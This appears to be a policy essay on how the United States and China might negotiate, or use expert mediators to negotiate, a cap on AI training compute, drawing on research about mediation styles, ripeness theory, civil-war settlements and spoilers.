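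China's commerce ministry counts the AI dialogue as part of He Lifeng's trade consultations with Bessent, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. Xinhua's short report on the September session, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI only in its last sentence. Li Chenggang, China's top trade negotiator, said a working group would continue the discussions the next day (The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*). Neither government has said whether the group included engineers.

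He Lifeng's place in the Politburo gives him access to the leadership, but Asia Society notes that the commerce and foreign ministries cannot make China's military, security and industrial agencies follow a common position. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits above the internet regulator and would have more authority over security questions. China's main AI safety association is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks rather than a government agency. Several of its members test models, but the association itself does not.

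Neither government has publicly named a dedicated technical team for the dialogue. In September, Kimmel said both were still in the early stages of recruiting experts. On 10 November, Bessent outlined plans for the dialogue but did not say whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

Running the dialogue through trade officials has advantages, because Bessent and He already know each other, meet often and can reach their leaders. But a tariff dispute could end the AI talks too, much as China suspended military and climate talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. The technical staff should therefore have separate permission to keep meeting when the ministers do not.

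### How a standing team can go wrong

MacCarthy and Schonander favour frequent meetings between government experts instead of negotiations. The experts would share methods of testing models and reducing risks, and put off discussing red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. A standing team could begin this way and draft treaty text only at home. But it would have to be open about the drafting, because Beijing might otherwise see the exchange as a trick to draw it into accepting limits.

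People who spend years on a treaty may also come to want it too much and play down its weaknesses. A government can guard against this by having officials outside the team judge whether each limit is verifiable. It can also appoint a sceptic to the team, which makes a unanimous report hard to dismiss as wishful thinking. The American delegation to the 1958 conference had Fisk as a neutral chairman and included Robert Bacher, a moderate supporter of a test ban, and Ernest Lawrence, who opposed one but fell ill and left before the end.

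Negotiators can also agree to terms their governments will not accept. In July 1982 the chief American and Soviet negotiators on medium-range missiles, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the Jura mountains. Both governments rejected it. Regular periods of work in their home ministries would help team members keep track of what their leaders will accept, but frequent rotation would break up the contacts that make a standing team useful. Replacing about a third of the staff each year might be a reasonable balance.

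The most serious danger is that governments talk instead of making decisions. Kimmel reports that American hawks think China gains from long negotiations because they delay changes to the status quo, and adds that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing. NATO and Warsaw Pact delegations discussed cuts in conventional forces in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 without producing a treaty. A new negotiation then produced one in 20 months. Soviet policy had changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, and the years in Vienna had probably taught both sides which definitions and inspections would work.

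Fifteen years is far too long to spend negotiating a compute agreement. Leaders could require their teams to bring a short list of unresolved points to every summit, with the consequences of another six months' delay stated for each. The leaders would then have to accept a text, reject it or openly choose to wait.

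## What expert mediators could do

A standing team works for one government and can't easily find out what the other would really accept, but a mediator may be able to. *Cultural Influences on Mediation in International Crises* (Inman, Kishi and colleagues, 2014) uses a standard definition of mediation, in which the disputants ask for or accept an outsider's help and settle their differences without force or the authority of the law.

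An arbitrator, unlike a mediator, makes a decision that both sides have promised to obey. A host only provides the rooms and security. An advocate wants a particular outcome. MIRI's researchers are advocates because they have already published the treaty they want, so they would make poor mediators, however well they understand compute limits.

### Three styles and their record

Researchers distinguish three styles of mediation. In facilitation, the mediator carries messages, arranges meetings and clears up misunderstandings. In formulation, the mediator also proposes terms. In manipulation (a technical term, not meant in the sinister sense), the mediator also offers rewards, such as aid for a side that makes a concession, or makes threats.

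Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006) compared these styles in international crises between 1918 and 2001. Manipulation was best at producing formal agreements, while facilitation was best at bringing lasting reductions in tension. Druckman and Waters (2006), in *Research Digest*, report that formulation was second best at producing agreements but, surprisingly, did not reduce tension.

| Style | Example in talks on a compute cap | Rank for producing agreements | Effect on later tension |
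| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facilitation | Ask each side in private why it wants its number | Third | Largest reduction |
| Formulation | Draft a clause that neither side has proposed | Second | No reduction |
| Manipulation | Offer chips or threaten sanctions | First | Less effective than facilitation |

The evidence on manipulation comes from few cases. *Politics by means other than war* (Beardsley, 2006), a dissertation that draws on the same database, counts 436 crises. Mediators took part in 131 of them and used manipulation in 44. If half of those 44 had ended well, the success rate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

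Comparisons are also unreliable because governments choose when to accept a mediator. If they accept one only when they are already close to a deal, mediators will get credit for agreements that would have happened anyway. If mediators save threats and rewards for the hardest crises, those methods will look worse than they are. Experiments can reduce this problem because researchers decide who gets a mediator. In the experiments in *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003), people who negotiated with a mediator were more likely to agree, finished sooner and were happier with the result. But unlike government negotiators, they did not have to answer to voters or generals.

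Beardsley (2008) argues in *Agreement without Peace?* that mediation can create artificial incentives to settle. As the mediator's influence fades, the agreement may prove less durable than one the parties would have made alone. For example, if a third country persuaded China to sign by promising it chips, China would have less reason to comply once the deliveries ended.

Few outsiders could pressure both the United States and China, so a mediator in compute talks would have to rely on facilitation and formulation, which have a weaker record than pressure of producing signed agreements.

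### Asking each side in private

A mediator could start work before the delegations meet. Ryan Hass, a former American official, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the Geneva meeting of May 2024 was "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. A mediator who had visited both capitals first could have warned the two sides that they weren't ready.

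The mediator can also ask each government whether it would accept a particular clause if the other did. If both say yes, the mediator tells them. If only one says yes, the mediator reports that there is no agreement, and the government that refused never learns that the other was willing. A government can therefore offer a concession through the mediator without weakening its bargaining position.

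The answers may not be honest, however. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, give an example in which two countries dispute something worth 1. War would cost the first country 0.1. It would cost the second either 0.1 or 0.5, and the first country considers both equally likely. Suppose each has an even chance of winning. The first country can demand 0.6, which the second will accept in either case. Or it can demand everything, which the second will accept only if war would cost it 0.5:

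expected result of demanding everything = ½ × 1 + ½ × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.7

The greedy demand is better on average, although it carries a 50% chance of war. The second country wants to convince the first that war would cost it little, but it would claim this whether or not it was true, so the first country ignores the claim. The second has the same reason to lie to a mediator. Fey and Ramsay prove that in this kind of bargaining, a mediator who knows only what the parties say can't improve the outcome. They also reanalysed data on past disputes and found that mediators who only passed on information, with no independent source, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

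Other game theorists, using different assumptions, find that a mediator who passes on only part of what each side says can make honesty safer. But under either set of assumptions, a mediator with independent knowledge is more useful. In 1990, when India and Pakistan seemed close to war, the American envoy Robert Gates showed both governments evidence from US intelligence and war games that neither would gain from fighting. A mediator in compute talks would need engineers who could independently estimate how fast a hidden cluster could exceed a cap, or what a lower cap would cost a developer.

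### One draft instead of two

If each delegation brings its own draft, every change looks like a concession. A mediator can avoid this through single-text drafting, which means asking both sides what they need and writing one draft that belongs to neither. Each side criticises the draft without having to accept any of it, and the mediator revises it. They repeat this until the mediator can't improve the text any further, and each side then says yes or no to the whole.

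President Jimmy Carter and his advisers used this method to mediate between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in September 1978. The first meetings between Egypt's Anwar Sadat and Israel's Menachem Begin went so badly that Carter mostly kept the two leaders apart. Over 13 days, the Americans carried drafts back and forth and wrote about 23 versions. Egypt wanted to regain the whole Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967, and Israel wanted to keep Egyptian tanks far from its border. The final text returned all of Sinai to Egypt but limited the forces Egypt could station there.

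The drafting method may deserve only part of the credit for the accords. As Beardsley's dissertation points out, Egypt and Israel had learned from five wars how damaging conflict was, Sadat had already taken the risk of visiting Jerusalem in 1977, and neither government wanted to alienate Washington. Carter also had American aid to offer. The two governments never carried out the part of the accords on Palestinian self-government.

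In compute talks, the method would probably suit the technical annexes best. A mediator could carry a draft notification form between the teams and record the reason for each change, so that later negotiators know why a field exists. The mediator should write every version in English and Chinese.

### Settling facts and keeping secrets

Some disputes are about facts, such as how many H100s a new Chinese chip is equivalent to. Neither delegation will trust the other's experts. In joint fact-finding, the mediator gets both sides to choose a panel together and to agree on the question, the test and the sample of chips before anyone sees a result.

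In the UN negotiations on the law of the sea in the 1970s, India proposed that mining companies pay $60 million in advance for each site on the deep seabed, while the United States wanted no advance payment. The delegates came to accept an economic model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a fair guide. According to the model, India's proposed fee would make mining almost impossible, but companies could afford a smaller one, and both governments changed their positions. The United States still refused to sign the treaty in 1982, largely because it objected to the rules on seabed mining.

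Mediators can also hold information that neither side will give the other. For example, country A might accept a cap as low as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and country B one as high as 5 × 10²⁵. Neither will reveal its limit, because the other would then insist on it. A mediator who knew both limits could tell them that a deal was possible without revealing either number. But if A claims that its lowest acceptable cap is 6 × 10²⁵, the mediator will wrongly report that no deal is possible. Cryptographic methods can compare the two numbers without showing them to anyone, but they can't stop a country from misstating its limit.

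A mediator's files would attract spies, especially if they included chip locations or test results for unreleased models. The mediator should therefore collect as little information as possible, store it on a machine that can be unlocked only with keys from both governments, and destroy it when the talks end.

### A dispute over 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

Suppose country A wants to ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and country B wants the ban to start at 10²⁵. Each insists its own number is the responsible choice, and neither has moved in three rounds of talks. They could settle on the logarithmic midpoint, about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

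The mediator instead asks each delegation privately what would go wrong if the agreement used the other side's proposed cap. A's delegates say that two of their companies have promised customers models that will each take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. They also doubt that anyone could enforce the lower cap, because a hidden site would reach it ten times sooner than the higher one.

B's delegates turn out to be worried about the number of 10²⁶ FLOP training runs more than about any single model. Their country can spare enough chips for about two such runs a year, and they expect A to carry out twenty and learn something from each. They also want to hear about a new model before A has finished it.

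Splitting the difference would therefore have failed both sides. It would have banned the models that A's companies had promised, and A could still have used the chips for its twenty large runs to do more than 60 runs at the new limit.

The mediator drafts a different clause that caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, limits each country to four runs a year above 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires 30 days' notice before each of those runs. A's companies can train the models they promised, while B gets advance warning and an equal limit on the number of large runs. A gives up most of its planned runs and will probably ask for something in return, such as more inspections in B.

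The mediator should point out that the draft would require inspectors to count runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings back A's worry about hidden sites. A may accept that risk, because a small hidden run would exceed the quota but wouldn't produce a model larger than the treaty allows.

The mediator could also look for an outside standard. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) reposted, reports that South Korean rules and a Chinese framework both use reference points near 10²⁶, and that a draft American bill would set a comparable threshold. That would help A's case, but B could fairly object that those thresholds identify models for closer scrutiny and don't prohibit them.

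Real delegations might hide their concerns, or just want to win. The mediator can still check some of what A says by asking to see the contracts and having engineers work out how quickly a hidden site could reach each cap.

### The UN's standby team and an equivalent for AI

The UN keeps a small group of specialists who advise mediators. They can deploy within 72 hours or advise remotely, free of charge, according to the UN's *Standby Team of Senior Mediation Advisers*. Their subjects include ceasefires, constitutions, natural resources and the design of talks, but the UN doesn't list AI among them. Members work full time and are based at home between assignments, according to the UN's *2021 SBT recruitment notice*. Part-time experts take on work the full-time team can't cover.

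The UN's Standby Team of mediation advisers carried out 148 assignments in 2024. The European Union's *Support to the UN Standby Team of Senior Mediation Advisors* (2026) lists drafting options for peace agreements among the team's tasks and records an EU contribution of €3 million for the two years from January 2026. The number of assignments measures demand, not success. Reports on what the team achieved are sensitive, and the UN shares them only on request, so outsiders can't judge how often its advice changed an outcome.

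The UN recruits its team of mediation experts every year to meet current needs, so it could add an AI specialist fairly easily. The office that supports the team also wants to develop guidance on digital technologies, according to the United Nations' *Mediation Support Unit*. But one specialist would not be enough for talks on a compute cap. A mediator would need at least a chip engineer, someone who has managed a large training run, a model evaluator, a verification specialist and an arms control lawyer. Several of them should speak both English and Chinese, and they should not all come from American allies.

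An AI team would also have to work differently from the UN's. Advisers could not handle confidential chip data from home. They would have to follow the talks for years, because an expert who arrived within 72 hours would not know why negotiators had rejected an earlier draft. They would also cost more. Eight specialists at an assumed $400,000 a year each would cost $3.2 million a year, roughly twice what the EU gives the UN team. Developers could easily afford that, but a mediator who took their money would look biased.

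### Channels and candidates

Track 1 talks are between government officials. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, and Track 2 talks include only private experts, many of them former officials. The United States and China have held Track 2 talks on AI for much longer than they have held their current official dialogue.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman, who takes part with Hass, says in the Brookings conversation that mutual interest rather than mutual trust has sustained it. He values its deniability, which lets experts explore ideas that either government can disown. Hass describes progress as jagged, with sudden advances after meetings that seem to achieve nothing. Both credit the dialogue with testing ideas and improving understanding, but not with any particular agreement.

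The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At their March 2024 meeting in Beijing, the participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. No government has to follow the statement, but negotiators could borrow from its wording.

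Private mediators have already brought the two countries' experts together. In July and October 2023, the Shaikh Group, which works mainly on Middle East conflicts, convened meetings in Geneva between experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere and experts from Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua. These meetings are the closest known precedent for mediated talks on frontier AI, but they produced no public agreement on training.

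The Vatican has more experience of mediating between states. It mediated a border dispute that had brought Chile and Argentina close to war in 1978, and the two countries signed a treaty in 1984. Wiaterek, in *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?*, suggests that the Vatican's academy of sciences could host a study week or a regular forum for American and Chinese scientists. The Pope could later invite officials to negotiate. Wiaterek acknowledges that the Vatican has no formal ties with China. The Vatican also recognises Taiwan, which may be an even greater obstacle for Beijing.

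Some possible mediators have also become advocates. In July 2026 the Vatican hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates that issued a declaration on disarming AI, according to GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). In the same article, GCSP director Thomas Greminger calls for a global compact on extreme AI risk. Geneva has secure meeting rooms and many experienced diplomats, but a government that wants to race may not see the Vatican or GCSP as neutral.

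The UN Secretary-General can offer "good offices", using the position's standing to help governments settle a dispute. Global Observatory's *On UN Good Offices, the Less the Council Agrees* (2026) argues that this role matters more when the Security Council is divided. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, but Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes American consent unlikely. Singapore may be more practical because both governments deal with it easily and it has hosted sensitive summits.

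### Mediating for companies

Rival developers could use a mediator too. Three companies might each be willing to delay a large training run if the other two did. Each could tell the mediator so in private, and the mediator would announce the delay only if all three agreed. This would be legally risky in the United States, because courts can treat competitors who coordinate through a middleman as conspirators. A mediator could more safely help them agree on how to count training compute or report incidents.

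A mediator could also help a company and its government write rules that engineers can follow. In negotiated rulemaking, a US agency invites affected companies and other interested groups to draft a regulation together, often with a neutral facilitator, and then publishes the draft for comment. Studies in the 1990s disagreed about whether this saved time or prevented lawsuits. If the agency still has the final say, a company can't use mediation to veto a licensing rule.

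*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, surveyed and interviewed experts on AI governance. The experts ranked companies lowest for trustworthiness and other governance qualities, but recognised that companies had essential technical knowledge. The study recommends bringing in people who develop models instead of relying on policy staff. It also finds near-term cooperation most feasible on capacity-building, incident reporting and shared definitions of risk, so a mediator might start there.

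### Whether two great powers need a mediator

The United States and China can already talk directly through their embassies, a trade channel and meetings between their leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their main nuclear arms treaties without a mediator. A mediator might leak secrets or push for a weak deal to get credit for it. Beardsley's dissertation also warns that governments sometimes accept mediation only to stall, and the United States and China could use that time to buy more chips.

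Great powers have accepted help from mediators before. In 1905 President Theodore Roosevelt helped Russia and Japan end their war by urging Japan to give up its demand for a cash payment and Russia to give up half of the island of Sakhalin. Between 1969 and 1971 Pakistan carried messages between Washington and Beijing, and Henry Kissinger began his secret trip to China from Pakistan. The United States and China had no diplomatic relations then, so they needed a messenger more than they do now. Today they are more likely to want help with a specific task, such as running a panel on chip equivalence, and they wouldn't have to call it mediation.

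Cultural differences between adversaries are not a good reason to expect mediation to fail. Inman and colleagues found that these differences affected whether a crisis was mediated, but not whether mediation reduced tension.

Almost nobody has written about mediating a limit on training compute, and nobody appears to have tested it. The research on mediation styles covers crises in which governments feared war, and the Vatican proposal is a blog post. Simulated negotiations would be an inexpensive first test. Researchers could have groups of retired officials and engineers negotiate the dispute over 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and randomly assign a mediator to half of the groups. If mediation raised the share of groups that reached agreement from 50% to 70%, they would need about 90 groups with a mediator and 90 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Another 90 groups could have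 a mediator without technical staff, to test whether independent knowledge matters as much as Fey and Ramsay's theory predicts.

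## Which features of armed-conflict mediation do not carry over

Mediators learned most of their methods in wars, and some of those methods depend on conditions that talks on compute lack, such as a deadlock that hurts both sides or a stronger country that can sometimes protect each from the other. The claims about war below come from published research, but the entries about compute are inferences because none of that research covers limits on training.

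| Feature | Published claim about war | Inference for compute talks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ripeness | Serious talks start when both sides feel trapped in a costly deadlock | Racers still expect to gain, though a shared fright can open talks |
| Ceasefire | Nearly all serious civil-war talks produce at least a ceasefire accord | Outsiders can't easily see a halt in training |
| Outside guarantor | Civil wars rarely settle without one | Nobody can guarantee a US-Chinese deal, but both countries keep their armies |
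| Deliberate ambiguity | Vague settlements need stronger guarantees | It can help with status and purpose but ruins a threshold |
| Delay | Old proposals become attractive once both sides are stuck | The numbers in old proposals go out of date |
| Final settlement | A settlement succeeds if it ends the war for five years | The rules need revision for as long as they apply |
| Parties | Each side needs a leader who can deliver its compliance | Governments can compel companies, so companies needn't be parties |
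| Spoilers | Leaders who see peace as a threat use violence to wreck it | Violators can wreck a compute deal without violence |

### Ripeness without a stalemate

Zartman (2000) argues in *Ripeness* that good terms achieve nothing until the moment is right, whereas most writing on negotiation is about finding the right terms. A conflict is ripe when both sides believe they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate" and see a possible way out through talks. In such a stalemate, neither side can escalate to victory and the deadlock hurts both, though not necessarily equally. Because ripeness depends on belief, a side that doesn't recognise a real deadlock isn't ready to negotiate. Ripeness is necessary for serious talks but doesn't guarantee that they will start or succeed.

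One of Zartman's cases is El Salvador, where the FMLN rebels launched the largest offensive of the civil war in November 1989 and got into the capital. They failed to set off a popular uprising, but the army failed to crush them. Alvaro de Soto, the UN mediator, later wrote that the outcome showed both sides they couldn't win by force.

The United States and China are not in that position. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* (2026), an analysis of the May summit in Beijing, quotes Bessent as saying that Washington could discuss AI safety "because we are in the lead". Remler did tell the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". But a stalemate has to hurt both sides, and a developer that trains a larger model still expects a better product and more revenue.

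*Timing Mediation Initiatives*, a handbook for mediators by Zartman and de Soto, lists signs of a stalemate, such as failed escalations, rising casualties and war costs that crowd out other spending. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a very expensive training run that gave its owner no advantage over rivals.

Even a real stalemate would not make a cap stable. Zartman writes that a stalemate changes how the parties see the game, from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken, in which a clash is the worst result for both. The invented scores below again run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the American score first.

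| | China restrains | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| US races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If *p* is the probability, in Washington's judgement, that China will restrain itself:

expected score for restraint = 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

expected score for racing = 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

Restraint is better for Washington only when *p*, the probability that China complies, is below one half. Washington holds back if it expects China to race, but an inspector's report that China is complying gives Washington a reason to race. In the assurance game, the same report made restraint more attractive.

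Responding to violations can remove the temptation to cheat. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d* and the other side then races too, cheating has an average payoff of 4 − 3*d*. That is worse than the 3 for mutual restraint when *d* is above one third, whereas the threshold in the prisoner's dilemma is one half. But the threat is harder to believe in chicken, because the government that races in reply scores 1 when it could have scored 2 by holding back. This fits Zartman's warning that pain alone produces unstable agreements. He thinks negotiators have to add what he calls a mutually enticing opportunity, a future that both sides prefer to the conflict. He found few cases in which such an opportunity opened talks by itself.

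Mediators have sometimes created a stalemate by force, as NATO did when it bombed Bosnian Serb positions in 1995. The equivalent in compute talks would be making the AI race more dangerous to frighten the competitors, which no responsible mediator would do. Pressure can also backfire. American pressure on Iran during the hostage crisis of 1979–81 gave Tehran a reason to hold out, and chip controls may likewise persuade Beijing to build its own chips instead of bargaining. Zartman concedes that his theory makes prevention look unpromising because ripeness is hard to reach so far ahead of a conflict. A compute cap faces the same difficulty, since it is meant to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened.

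The best counter-argument is that a scare can lead parties to negotiate without a stalemate. The theory partly allows for this, since Zartman counts South Africa as ripe for negotiation in 1990 because both sides saw a catastrophe coming, not because of casualties already suffered. Events in 2026 partly tested the argument. In May, Mehta told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. The two governments held such talks in September, after the alarm over Mythos and without anything like a stalemate.

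The two countries have so far agreed to no limit on training. A defender of ripeness theory could say that a dialogue about risks isn't a serious negotiation, and Zartman separates serious talks from tactical ones. But that defence would make the theory hard to refute, and critics have already called it circular. Zartman answers that researchers can look for ripeness in what the parties say about pain and deadlock, before the outcome of the talks is known. The two countries weren't ripe in May by that test, yet the talks began anyway. It is still unknown whether a fright is also enough to produce a cap.

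The alarm that follows an incident fades, and ripe moments can be short. Zartman describes Bosnia's as brief and Angola's as longer, and adds that missing a moment often hastens its end. Negotiators who hope to use the next alarming incident would need a draft ready before it happens.

### A pause in training is not a ceasefire

Civil war negotiations often produce a ceasefire even when they fail to bring peace. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) covers 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The two sides held formal talks in 17 of them, and 16 of those produced at least a ceasefire accord. A ceasefire saves lives from the first day, and people near the front can hear when it breaks down.

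Unlike with a ceasefire, nobody can identify the people saved by a halt in training, while the cost of idle chips appears in the developer's next accounts. Outsiders also hear nothing if the run restarts, and the monitors that might detect it from power use are still experimental.

A ceasefire or a training pause can give a side time to prepare for when it ends. During Nigeria's civil war of 1967–70, the government refused a ceasefire because it expected the rebel leader, Ojukwu, to use the time to rearm. The Ibo, the people he led, refused because they feared a massacre. If a training pause did not limit chip production, each country could likewise keep adding chips, and a developer could resume training from a saved copy of its model on the day the pause ended.

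Mediators of armed conflicts also have experience with hidden violations, so the difference from compute limits is partly one of degree. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 2000) describes parties that sign an agreement and then comply just enough to look sincere while keeping their offensive strength. The Khmer Rouge signed the Paris accords on Cambodia and then refused to demobilise. But fighters have to use a hidden arms cache to gain from it, and other people then notice, whereas a secret training run produces a model that its owner can use quietly for months.

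### Nobody can guarantee the deal

Walter mainly tries to explain why civil wars so seldom end in negotiated settlements. To settle, the two sides have to disband their armies and join a single state, and a side that has disarmed may not survive an attack. Even when both want peace, neither can credibly promise to keep the agreement. Scholars call this a commitment problem. An outside power can solve it by protecting both sides until a new government and army exist. In Zimbabwe in 1979, the Patriotic Front guerrillas signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them there until the new government took over. Their leader Robert Mugabe called it "really vital" that some of these troops stood guard where his fighters assembled.

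| Civil wars, 1940–90 | Settled | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 |
| Without a guarantee, talks held | 2 | 11 |
| Without a guarantee, no talks | 0 | 24 |

Walter compares the six guaranteed settlements with all 35 wars that had no guarantee. A comparison with only the 11 in which the sides held talks is fairer, and it still strongly favours guarantees. The two exceptions, Colombia and Yemen, support the theory because neither side there had an organised army to disband. However, even if the six cases were a random sample, six successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 61%. Outside powers may also choose easier cases to guarantee, and Walter found the strongest guarantees in the less bloody wars.

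Walter's *Committing to Peace* (2001) finds that 62% of civil-war negotiations between 1940 and 1992 led to a signed agreement, but that the parties never carried out almost half of those agreements. Walter concludes that talks often fail because of what happens after signature, not because the conflict was unripe. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020), a review of many later studies, finds a strong link between peacekeepers and peace but also discusses the limits of the statistics.

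A believable guarantor needs an interest in the outcome, enough force to punish either side, and a visible sign of resolve, such as troops on the ground. No third country has the force to punish the United States or China, and either can veto action by the UN Security Council.

The lack of a guarantor matters less for a compute cap than for a civil-war settlement. By Walter's count, 55% of wars between states ended through negotiation, compared with 20% of civil wars. Walter explains that states keep their armies and borders after they sign, so a state whose enemy cheats is in roughly the same position as before. A compute cap would also leave both countries with their armed forces and their existing models.

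That reassurance no longer holds if cheating could give one side a lead the other could never recover from. Restraint would then resemble disarming in a civil war, where Walter notes that groups may reject even a plan that is 95% safe. The risk depends on how strict the limits are. A high cap leaves each country the training chips it needs to respond quickly, but under a pause that retires those chips, a country that cheated with a hidden stock would face a rival that has none, so the strictest limits would most need a guarantor.

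Other countries could still do part of a guarantor's job. Chip suppliers could stop deliveries to a violator, and in her book Walter credits both outsiders who verify the transition and those who enforce it. A neutral inspectorate could tell each side what the other was doing, but it couldn't protect either side.

### Vague words and exact numbers

Diplomats sometimes choose words that each side can read in its own way, a practice known as constructive ambiguity and often associated with Henry Kissinger. He helped write one example, the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait say there is one China, and does not challenge that view. Beijing could present this as progress, while Washington could say it had only noted what others believed. The two governments then built a relationship without settling the question.

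Their AI talks already have some of this vagueness. Reporters asked Trump after the Beijing summit whether the guardrails he had discussed with Xi covered biological, nuclear or cyber risks, and he replied, "Could be, yeah." The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy argues that both governments have strong reasons to keep the ambiguity, because it lets them talk while they continue to compete.

A compute threshold can't be left ambiguous in this way. Suppose a treaty bans "very large" training runs, which country A takes to mean above 10²⁶ FLOP and country B above 10²⁵. A developer in A starts a run on 50,000 H100-class chips at 40% of their peak. The run passes B's limit on day 6 and A's on day 58, so for more than seven weeks B considers it a violation while A considers it lawful. The Taiwan formula has lasted for decades because neither side has forced a decision, but an ambiguous threshold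 would cause a dispute as soon as someone trained a large model.

Ambiguity has drawbacks in civil wars too. Walter sees a pattern across the guaranteed settlements, in which vaguer terms needed stronger guarantees. The settlement that ended Sudan's war in 1972 gave the south its own regional government and tax revenue, split the southern army command equally between northerners and southerners, and needed only a personal promise of safety from the Ethiopian emperor. The Lebanese agreement of 1976 ignored the political and religious issues between the factions, and Syria backed it with about 30,000 soldiers. If the pattern holds beyond Walter's six cases, a compute agreement without a guarantor needs unusually exact terms.

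Some parts of a treaty could still be vague. The two governments don't have to agree on why they are accepting limits or on who is ahead. The treaty could also be vague about Taiwan's role. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", which lets it take on obligations without settling whether it is a state. Similar wording might allow an inspection system that covers TSMC's records and that Beijing could accept.

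### Waiting and finishing

Patience often helps in peace talks. Chester Crocker, an American diplomat, spent most of the 1980s trying to get Cuban troops out of Angola and South African troops out of Namibia. The talks progressed only in 1988, after heavy fighting had ended in a stalemate. Zartman observes that parties who reach this point usually take up years-old proposals. Those proposals can still fit because the disputed territory is still there.

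An old proposal for a compute cap fits less well because better algorithms let developers train more capable models under the same cap every year. If mediators waited for both sides to feel stuck, developers would train stronger models in the meantime, and a later agreement can't undo that training. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy concludes that AI doesn't allow time for extended diplomacy.

The one benefit of delay is that it gives engineers time to develop sealed processors that could replace some inspectors, though someone has to fund that work in the meantime. War also changes during talks, as each offensive moves the front line and the terms each side will accept, but a later offensive can reverse those changes, while advances in AI are not reversed in this way.

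Peace mediators usually aim for an end point, when the fighters have gone home and the guarantor can leave. Walter counts a settlement as successful if it ends the war for at least five years. A compute cap could meet the same standard by lasting five years unchanged, even if better algorithms had made it useless by then.

Peace agreements also need upkeep. Zartman described the 1994 ceasefire in Nagorno-Karabakh as unstable because the negotiators never developed it into a settlement, and a full-scale war followed in 2020. But a peace agreement can become easier to keep as armies disband and former enemies share a government, while a compute cap gets harder to keep as smaller clusters become able to train dangerous models. A mediator who helps write a cap should therefore expect to hand over to a permanent technical commission.

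### Companies are not armed groups

A government has to negotiate with rebels because it can't make them stop fighting. Zartman therefore stresses that each side needs a valid spokesman, a leader whose signature its members will obey. An AI company, by contrast, has no troops or territory, and a state that passes a licensing law can order it to stop training. Governments can therefore agree on limits without the company's signature, although they need its engineers' advice.

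In practice the difference is smaller, at least for now. The White House Accord is a voluntary agreement between a president and six companies, and Ebner and colleagues observe that many crucial decisions about AI already come from deals between governments and companies. Until Congress passes a law, American developers can bargain over limits almost as if they were parties. Rebel leaders don't always control their fighters either. In the 1960s, for example, Yemen's royalists had to negotiate with tribal sheikhs before each large operation.

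The need for a valid spokesman does carry over to governments. A president can announce a cap, but Congress may refuse to enact it and the next president may abandon it. China's commerce ministry, which takes part in the AI dialogue, can't commit the country's military. A mediator would have to ask each delegation what it can deliver.

### How far "spoilers" fit

Stedman defines spoilers as leaders and parties who think an emerging peace threatens their power, worldview or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Spoilers exist only after at least two sides have publicly committed to a peace process. Angola's UNITA rebels lost an election in 1992 and went back to war, which killed about 300,000 people. In Rwanda in 1994, extremists who rejected a peace agreement killed more than 800,000.

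Strictly applied, the term "spoiler" fits nobody in the AI debate, because no compute agreement exists to spoil and a developer that lobbies against one is taking part in politics. If states did sign a cap, companies and other states could undermine it without violence. A company that secretly exceeded the cap would resemble Stedman's "inside" spoiler, which signs an agreement and then cheats by stealth. A state that stayed out and rented chips to violators would resemble an "outside" spoiler.

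His division of spoilers by their aims is more useful. The counterparts here are inferences.

| Type | Aim in war | Possible counterpart under a cap | Stedman's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited | A fixed demand, such as security or a share of power | A developer that needs to finish one promised model | Meet the demand if the other parties can accept it |
| Greedy | More whenever the cost is low | A developer or state that exploits every gap in inspections | Meet its limited aims and block further demands |
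| Total | Complete power | A government set on building superintelligence first | Defeat it or push it to the margins |

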